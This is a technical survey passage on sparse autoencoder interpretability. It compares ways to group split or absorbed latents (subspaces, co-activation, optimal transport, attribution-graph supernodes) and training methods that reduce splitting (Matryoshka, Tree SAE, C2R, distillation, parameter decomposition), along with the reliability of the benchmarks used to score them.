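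### When to keep a subspace

Averaging some groups of latents destroys the information that made them worth grouping. For example, seven latents for the days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, average to zero. Projecting them onto the best single direction keeps only half of their energy, while projecting them onto the plane of the circle keeps all of it.

Principal component analysis can show which case applies. One adds up the contributions of the latents in the group on each input and measures how much of the total energy lies along successive perpendicular directions, without first subtracting the average:

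| Group | Energy along successive directions | Suitable unit |
|---|---|---|
| Three latents with the same direction | 100% | One direction |
| Three marks with a shared parent | 67%, 17%, 17% | One direction for punctuation, three dimensions to tell the marks apart |
| Thirty siblings with a shared parent | 52%, then 1.7% for each of 29 others | One direction for the parent |
| Seven days around a circle | 50%, 50% | A plane |
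| Three unrelated latents with perpendicular directions | 33%, 33%, 33% | No merge without other evidence |

The first percentage is nearly the same for the thirty siblings and the seven days, so the other percentages matter too. Even an equal split among perpendicular directions doesn't rule out a merge. Bhalla and colleagues point out that latents spanning a curve's subspace may be almost perpendicular to one another. Evidence that such latents belong together has to come from their activations or effects.

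A subspace works better when the user needs to reconstruct the activation vectors, distinguish the members of the group or move from one value to another. Bhalla and colleagues projected Llama 3.1 8B's activation vectors for days and colours onto a separate subspace for each concept, spanned by three latents. The projections reproduced the original shapes more faithfully than plots of the latents' activations did. The activations may be less faithful because an encoder can leave a latent inactive on inputs where its direction is still useful.

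### Grouping by direction and joint firing

Clustering latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors requires only the SAE's weights. Engels and colleagues used this method to find the circles of days, months and years. It works well for sibling latents with a strong common parent and for curves whose neighbouring latents point in similar directions, but it can miss latents that cover distant parts of a curve.

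Bhalla and colleagues compared decoder cosine with four measures based on activations. They took the three latents that best represented each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), only nine latents in all, and checked which measures separated the three sets. Decoder cosine and the correlation between activations did not. Conditional co-activation, which measures how often one latent fires given that another does, and the couplings of an Ising model separated them most clearly. Conditional co-activation would be zero for latents that never fire together, so its success here suggests that some of these latents do fire together.

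An Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, treats each latent as a switch that is either on or off. It has one number for how readily each latent turns on and another, the coupling, for how strongly each pair is tied together. If there were only two latents, their coupling would be

J₁₂ = ¼ log [P(both on) P(both off) / (P(only first on) P(only second on))]

The coupling between two latents is zero if they are independent, positive if they fire together more often than chance predicts, and strongly negative if they exclude each other. The full model fits all the pairs at once, which reduces the coupling between two latents that are related only through a third. Bhalla and colleagues treat strong couplings of either sign as a reason to group latents, so the method can find latents split from the same concept even if they never fire together.

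In Llama 3.1 8B, grouping latents after training recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The researchers nevertheless call this grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

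Mutual exclusion is also weak evidence of a shared parent. A comma latent and a latent for the word "the" never fire on the same token, although neither is a kind of the other. Two latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together by chance only once in 100 million tokens, so a sample of a million tokens is too small to determine whether they exclude each other.

Merging latents because they often fire together can combine features that the network treats as independent. Bussmann and colleagues note that SAEs can make the same mistake. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, but a user may well want to tell them apart.

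### Grouping by context or topic

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use optimal transport to measure the distance between latents. They describe each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, giving stronger activations more weight. They represent each token by joining its activation vectors from all the model's layers into one long vector. The distance between two latents is the smallest average distance needed to move one weighted set of points onto the other.

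This can link siblings because it requires the latents to fire in similar contexts, not on the same tokens. In the punctuation example, the distance from c + u₁ is √2, or about 1.41, to c + u₂ and 2 to a perpendicular vector of the same length.

The researchers tested their groups on circuits, which are graphs of the latents that contribute to a particular output. For each group, a language model described what half of the latents had in common and then tried to pick out a withheld member from a set that included latents from other groups. The table shows how often it succeeded:

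| Grouping method | Gemma-2-2B, 50 latents | GPT-2, 50 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 200 latents | GPT-2, 200 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport between contexts | 60% | 69% | 64% | 74% |
| Decoder cosine | 52% | 69% | 55% | 72% |
| Distance between decoder directions | 55% | 56% | 62% | 72% |
| Language model | 58% | 65% | Not tested | Not tested |

Transport helped most in Gemma and gave little or no improvement over decoder cosine in GPT-2. These groups contain latents from different layers, whose decoder directions are harder to compare, so transport's advantage might be smaller for split latents within one dictionary.

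Cao and colleagues also prove that if a latent is 0.1 closer to one group than to the next closest, it is assigned correctly as long as the error in estimating its distribution is below 0.05. They advise leaving a latent ungrouped when this margin is small.

Similarity of topic may be enough to justify merging latents when the goal is to sort documents. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that each represented a whole document. They estimated which words went with each latent, averaged those words' embeddings and clustered the averages into a chosen number of topics. Changing the number of topics did not require retraining the SAE.

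To test the topics, Girrbach and Akata asked a language model to pick out an unrelated word mixed in with five words from a topic. On five collections of text, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time with 50 topics and 40 per cent with 500, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The best competing method scored 45 and 32 per cent. These results show that the merged topics make sense to a language model standing in for a human reader. They don't show that the embedding model uses each topic as a unit, and Girrbach and Akata describe the latents as themes rather than controls for steering a model.

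### Grouping by role in an attribution graph

For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how parts of a network influence one another and the output. These graphs can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers often combine nodes with similar roles into supernodes. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph might have one supernode for Texas and another for producing the answer "Austin".

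According to *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), earlier researchers mostly formed these groups by hand, looking at the text on which each node fired most strongly and the output tokens it promoted. Manual grouping lets researchers use knowledge that no simple similarity score contains, but it is slow and depends on their judgement.

Arora and colleagues automated the process for individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured how similar two neurons were in the input tokens that activated them and in the output tokens they promoted, then took the harmonic mean of the two similarities, counting negative values as zero. The harmonic mean is high only when both similarities are high. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, but an ordinary average of 0.5.

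When neurons were divided into 64 groups this way, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 to 23 per cent of pairs for three standard clustering methods. The groups were still not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 1 means that every neuron is far closer to its own group than to any other.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model group features according to written rules. The model must leave weak or noisy features ungrouped. It must also keep features for a concept, features that make the network output the concept's name, and features that suppress a word in separate groups. Under these rules, the model would not group a feature that recognises Texas with one that promotes the word "Texas", even if both fire in the same passage.

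A supernode describes the roles that latents play on a particular prompt or set of prompts. Comma and full-stop latents might both help a model identify a list of abbreviations but play different roles when it predicts whether a new sentence comes next. Before using a supernode as a general unit, a researcher would need to check that its latents also play similar roles on other tasks.

### Testing a merge

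With labelled examples, detection is the easiest property to test. The merged detector should find examples that its individual members miss without adding many false alarms, which can build up in a large group. If each of 30 latents fires wrongly on a different 0.1 per cent of non-punctuation tokens, the merged detector fires wrongly on 3 per cent of them. In a text where a tenth of the tokens are punctuation, that is 27 false alarms for every 100 punctuation tokens.

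A probe that combines several latents learns a weight for each one from labelled examples, as in Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task. This both selects the latents to group and tests how well they detect the concept together. But good recall does not show that the latents share a feature, because a probe that combined a comma latent with a digit latent could perfectly detect "comma or digit".

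The earlier test, which leaves out one member, is a better way to check for a shared direction. In the punctuation example, the average of the comma and full-stop latents has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the question-mark latent. The researcher can then remove this average from the network's activation vectors on question marks and compare the effect with the effect on commas and full stops.

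A fair control for this ablation is to remove a direction that also has a cosine of 0.58 with the question-mark latent but is otherwise random. This removes just as much of that latent, so if the original ablation has a larger expected effect, the difference is evidence for the shared feature. A fully random direction would be a weaker control because it would be almost perpendicular to the latent, so removing it would change very little.

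Steering tests whether adding the merged unit produces the effect its name suggests. If one member raises the score for "Austin" and another lowers it by the same amount, their effects cancel, and the two should not share a direction. If the merged unit is a subspace, the researcher also has to choose a position to move to. Bhalla and colleagues moved activation vectors between the average positions for different values of a concept, and the model's colour names and descriptions of temperature changed smoothly. Pushing along a single latent could take the vector off the curve those positions lie on.

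A poorly chosen group of latents can still change a model's answer if those latents are influential enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents that share a role and name, then suppresses the groups for one entity and amplifies those for another. For comparison, it intervenes in the same way on the most influential latents, regardless of name, adding latents until their total influence matches that of the named groups. If the named groups change the answer more reliably, the advantage comes from grouping by concept and not just from choosing influential latents.

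Each of these tests should use text that was not used to form the groups, preferably including text on another subject or in another style. A language model's output classifying the members as related is weaker evidence than a successful ablation or steering test because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

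## Training methods that reduce splitting

Researchers can change how the SAE trains so that learning a general latent lowers the loss even when the dictionary has room for many specific ones. Merging, by contrast, leaves the dictionary unchanged.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and trained the first ones to reconstruct the activation vector without help from the rest. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents and five nested prefixes, the smallest with 2,048 latents. The loss adds up the error of every prefix:

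|h − ĥ₂₀₄₈|² + |h − ĥ₆₁₄₄|² + |h − ĥ₁₄₃₃₆|² + |h − ĥ₃₀₇₂₀|² + |h − ĥ₆₅₅₃₆|²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The full loss adds an auxiliary term, also common in other SAEs, to this sum, and BatchTopK limits the number of active latents. A latent near the start affects all five errors, so it is most useful if it applies to many inputs, while one near the end affects only the last error and can be more specialised.

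The earlier punctuation example shows the effect. The activation vector on each mark is c + uᵢ, the three marks are equally common, and the dictionary has four latents with prefixes of one and four. Each of these dictionaries reconstructs every mark exactly when all four latents are available:

| First latent | Error of the one-latent prefix | Active latents per mark |
|---|---|---|
| Comma only, along c + u₁ | 1.33 | 1 |
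| Punctuation only, along c | 1.00 | 2 |
| Punctuation plus a third of each mark, along c + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3 | 0.67 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE favours the comma latent because a dictionary with that latent needs only one active latent per punctuation mark. The nested loss favours a general latent, unless using the extra active latent on other inputs would reduce the error more.

However, the best first latent combines the punctuation feature with part of each specific feature. This is hedging, and the later latents have to correct for it. Nesting therefore reduces absorption partly by allowing some hedging. Since hedging is worst in narrow dictionaries, it probably affects the 2,048 latents of the smallest prefix. The main benchmarks that Bussmann and colleagues used do not measure hedging directly.

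The first test of the Matryoshka SAE used artificial data with a tree of 20 features, in which child features occurred only with their parents. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents were inactive when their children were active, but in the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active.

The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that still responded to these names.

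On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the comparison with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE was:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAE took about 50 per cent longer to train. Its reconstructions were slightly worse, but when more latents could be active, they preserved the model's predictions about as well as other SAEs' reconstructions did. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of its scores improved or stayed stable, whereas other designs' scores often fell.

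### An explicit tree of latents

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but does not specify which latents are parents of which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent either a parent in an earlier layer of the dictionary or no parent. A child latent can be active only if its parent is, so it cannot be active in place of its assigned parent, as happens in absorption.

The loss has the same nested form as before:

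|h − ĥ₁|² + |h − (ĥ₁ + ĥ₂)|² + …

where ĥ₁ and ĥ₂ are the contributions of the first and second layers of latents, and any learned offset is left out. A fixed tree can leave many children attached to parents that are rarely active, so the researchers periodically reassigned dead latents to parents with a large accumulated error. In one test without reassignment, 8 per cent of the latents in one layer were dead at the end of training. With it, almost none were.

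Cao and colleagues also argue that two latents being active together is not enough to identify them as parent and child. One latent responded mainly to time words such as "today" and "morning". A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" looked like its child only because the time latent was also weakly active on those words. The researchers therefore trained a probe to detect the child's concept and also required both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to be similar to the probe's.

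In a comparison of SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, tree SAEs had less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs and were competitive with Matryoshka SAEs. MP-SAE, which chooses latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but had more splitting and absorption than TopK. Tree SAEs also had the largest share of parent–child pairs that met the second condition. Siblings were active together less than 3 per cent of the time.

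Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a weakness of the strict tree, and some pairs fail the second condition. The rule also fits poorly when a child feature sometimes occurs without its parent. If this happens 5 per cent of the time, the child latent must either miss those cases or rely on the parent latent being active when the parent feature is absent. Cao and colleagues' theoretical analysis allows another imperfect outcome, in which the parent latent learns the child's concept.

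### Penalising similar latents

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to ordinary sparsity penalties treating each input separately. Its method, cross-sample consistency regularisation, adds a penalty calculated over a whole batch of inputs.

Their lemma compares two latents, one for a general feature and one for a perpendicular specific feature. A share α of the general feature moves to the specific latent on the inputs where both features occur. If the features have strengths z₁ and z₂, the activations on such an input add up to

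(1 − α)z₁ + √((αz₁)² + z₂²)

As in the earlier account of absorption, this sum is smallest when the whole general feature moves.

The lemma assumes that both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs equally well. This requires the two strengths to have the same ratio on every input. If the ratio varies, absorption may be only partial. For SAEs that limit the number of active latents, the proof compares only α = 0 with α = 1. Moving half the general feature does not reduce that number, because both latents stay active.

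Jin and colleagues then consider the length of each latent's list of activations over the batch, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a batch has 90 ordinary S words and 10 occurrences of "short", and both features have strength 1:

| Share moved to the "short" latent | Sum of all activations | Sum of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.0 | 13.16 |
| 0.25 | 107.8 | 13.04 |
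| 1 | 104.1 | 13.96 |

The ordinary penalty is lowest under full absorption. The batch penalty is higher there, but its minimum is at 0.25 rather than 0. In general, the batch penalty reduces α only while

α > 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

where A is the total squared strength of the general feature on inputs where it occurs alone, and B is the total squared strength of the specific feature on inputs where both occur. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1 per cent of 4,555 absorbing pairs in their SAEs met this condition. The median ratio A/B was about 82, for which the threshold is 0.10. This part of the theory therefore predicts less absorption, but not its complete removal. It gives no protection when the general feature never occurs alone, as in complete splitting, because A is then zero and the threshold is 1.

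The loss they actually used has another factor. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and add

ρᵢⱼ² (|Zᵢ| + |Zⱼ|)

averaged over all the latents. Here |Zᵢ| is the length of latent i's activations over the batch, and ρᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero. A dictionary with perpendicular punctuation, comma, full-stop and question-mark latents incurs no penalty, while three combined latents with similarities of 0.5 do. This factor therefore discourages complete splitting even though the lemma's remedy does not. It could also distort features whose directions really do overlap in the network, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

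They tested C2R on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active. The comparison included OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions without regard to how active the latents are. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first two measures:

| Method | Absorption | Latents per letter | Average highest similarity between latents | Match to the model's original output (maximum 1) |
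|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

C2R clearly reduced absorption compared with BatchTopK, without making the reconstructions worse. Matryoshka's absorption was even lower in this test, according to Jin and colleagues' own figures, although they describe C2R's as the best. Matryoshka also had less absorption on Llama 3 8B (0.035 versus 0.041 for C2R), while C2R had less on Qwen3-8B (0.002 versus 0.003). Doubling the strength of the C2R penalty lowered absorption further on Gemma but began to harm reconstruction.

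### Reusing influential latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used the language model's own predictions to decide which latents to keep. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they scored each latent in its smallest prefix on many tokens. The score is

|aⱼ (g · dⱼ)|

where aⱼ is the latent's activation, dⱼ is its decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the model's next-token loss, which shows how small changes to the activation vector would affect the loss. They ranked latents by a high percentile of these scores and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 per cent of the total.

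The kept latents form a core for the next SAE. The loss is again the sum of the prefix errors plus an auxiliary term, but each prefix's reconstruction now uses the core as well as the first m other latents. Only the core's encoder directions carry over, and they stay fixed while everything else is retrained from random values. After seven cycles, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores.

Martin-Linares and Ling used this core to train new SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. The new SAEs showed less absorption and did better on a test of changing one attribute without affecting others, but automated interpretability scores fell sharply in the sparsest ones. In the main version, the core latents were exempt from the limit on active latents, so the new SAEs could have more active latents than the SAEs they were compared with. The exemption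 could also reduce absorption directly, because turning off a core latent would not allow another latent to be active in its place. However, a version that applied the limit to every latent showed similar trends.

Finding the core takes a lot of compute, but using it in a new SAE adds no compute to training. In a control with a random core of the same size, the core's activity fell towards zero during training, whereas the selected core stayed in use. This suggests that the selected directions are useful, but it does not show that separate training runs would find them independently, because the researchers copied them from one run to the next.

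### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weight matrices into simple pieces instead of learning a dictionary of activations. It tries to identify the few pieces that matter on each input. Each piece is a matrix of the form yvᵀ, which multiplies y by the dot product of v and the activation vector, then adds the result to the output. Braun and colleagues tested an early version on toy networks, including the compressed-computation network discussed earlier.

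The newer method VPD gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. During training, it multiplies the piece by

g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains. An important piece stays at full strength, but an unimportant one may have any strength from 0 to 1. The network's output should stay nearly the same in every case. Training also searches for the combinations of strengths that change the output most.

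This requirement discourages some kinds of splitting. Suppose the network has a piece ycᵀ that adds y to the output on every punctuation mark. It could not be replaced by three copies, each marked as important on only one kind of punctuation mark. On a comma, the two copies marked unimportant could still be present, so the output could be anywhere between y and 3y. The copies would also add up to three times the original weights. Pieces that read the separate directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ would not produce this extra output, because u₂ and u₃ have a dot product of zero with the comma's activation vector.

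*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tested the prediction that extra capacity would not cause more splitting. According to Shi and colleagues, the language model had about 67 million parameters, and the main decomposition provided 38,912 pieces. When the researchers provided half, twice or four times as many pieces, only about 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once in every million tokens. The number of active latents did grow with dictionary size in transcoders, which are sparse models trained to imitate parts of a network's computation.

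The stable total is good evidence that VPD does not keep dividing its pieces to fill the available capacity, but it does not show that each piece matches one feature or that the same pieces return in each run. The safeguard is also incomplete. Shi and colleagues report that, in a longer search for harmful combinations, some ways of removing supposedly unimportant pieces drastically changed the model's output.

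VPD also splits a mechanism that uses several directions or layers into several pieces, because each piece reads only one direction and belongs to one weight matrix. For example, reading both coordinates of the circle of weekdays takes at least two pieces. Researchers must then group the pieces, and the work on stochastic parameter decomposition, VPD's predecessor, left a general method for doing so to future research.

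### How reliable the scores are

Absorption and splitting scores from different papers are a poor basis for ranking SAE training methods because they depend on the settings. BatchTopK had an absorption rate of 0.49 in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison, which used 40 active latents, but 0.19 in Jin and colleagues', which used 100 active latents and different training text. Most of the scores also come from a single task, identifying the first letters of words.

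In the five-run comparison, most of the differences in absorption are large compared with the variation between runs, but the differences in splitting are not. An average of 1.04 latents per letter means about 27 latents for the 26 letters, and 1.10 means 28 or 29. All four confidence intervals for splitting overlap, so this comparison does not show that any of the methods reduces it.

Shi and colleagues describe an audit by Chanin (2026) of six other tests in the SAEBench suite. When a test was repeated on the same dictionary with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its scores ranged from 0.2 per cent of the average for some probing tests to 23 per cent for one version of targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. Under the audit's rule, two single scores must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations to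 count as different. That is less than 1 per cent of the score for those probing tests and about 90 per cent for that version of targeted probe perturbation.

The audit recommends against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation, two tests that Bussmann and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both cite in support of their methods. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents for an irrelevant cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On artificial data, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries ranked higher on this test than one containing the data's true features. Repeating the test many times would not fix this problem. The audit did not examine the absorption test.

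### Whether the network uses the hierarchy

Shi and colleagues describe the nesting in Matryoshka SAEs as a hierarchy imposed by the researcher. A tidy set of general and specific latents could therefore reflect the training method more than the network.

However, the nested loss does not produce a general latent for every group of features. Suppose the network has separate comma, full-stop and question-mark features but no shared punctuation direction. If the marks are equally common and the first prefix has one latent, a punctuation latent and a comma latent both leave an error of 2/3. The comma latent is active less often, so sparsity favours it. If the three features also share even a weak direction, the punctuation latent has the lower error. A general latent in an early prefix is therefore some evidence that the activation vectors share a component.

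Later layers do not necessarily use that component as a feature. Prieto and colleagues' networks gave related words shared directions without a separate feature for the topic, and an early latent could capture such a direction. In a Tree SAE, a child latent can be active only when its parent is, so their joint activity is not evidence that the network itself relates them. The gradient scores used in distillation come closer to measuring what later layers use, but they test the influence of individual latents rather than the relation between parent and child.

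A more direct test would remove a general latent's direction from inputs that also activate one of its children. The earlier experiment on the "short" latent was similar, but its dictionary had no built-in hierarchy.

Nesting has not yet shown a clear advantage in tests where researchers know more about what the SAE should find. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on models trained on board games, where the board positions are known. A Matryoshka SAE also recovered only about one of the 3,200 equally common features in the earlier artificial data. Nesting may not be the main cause, because BatchTopK did almost as badly without it.
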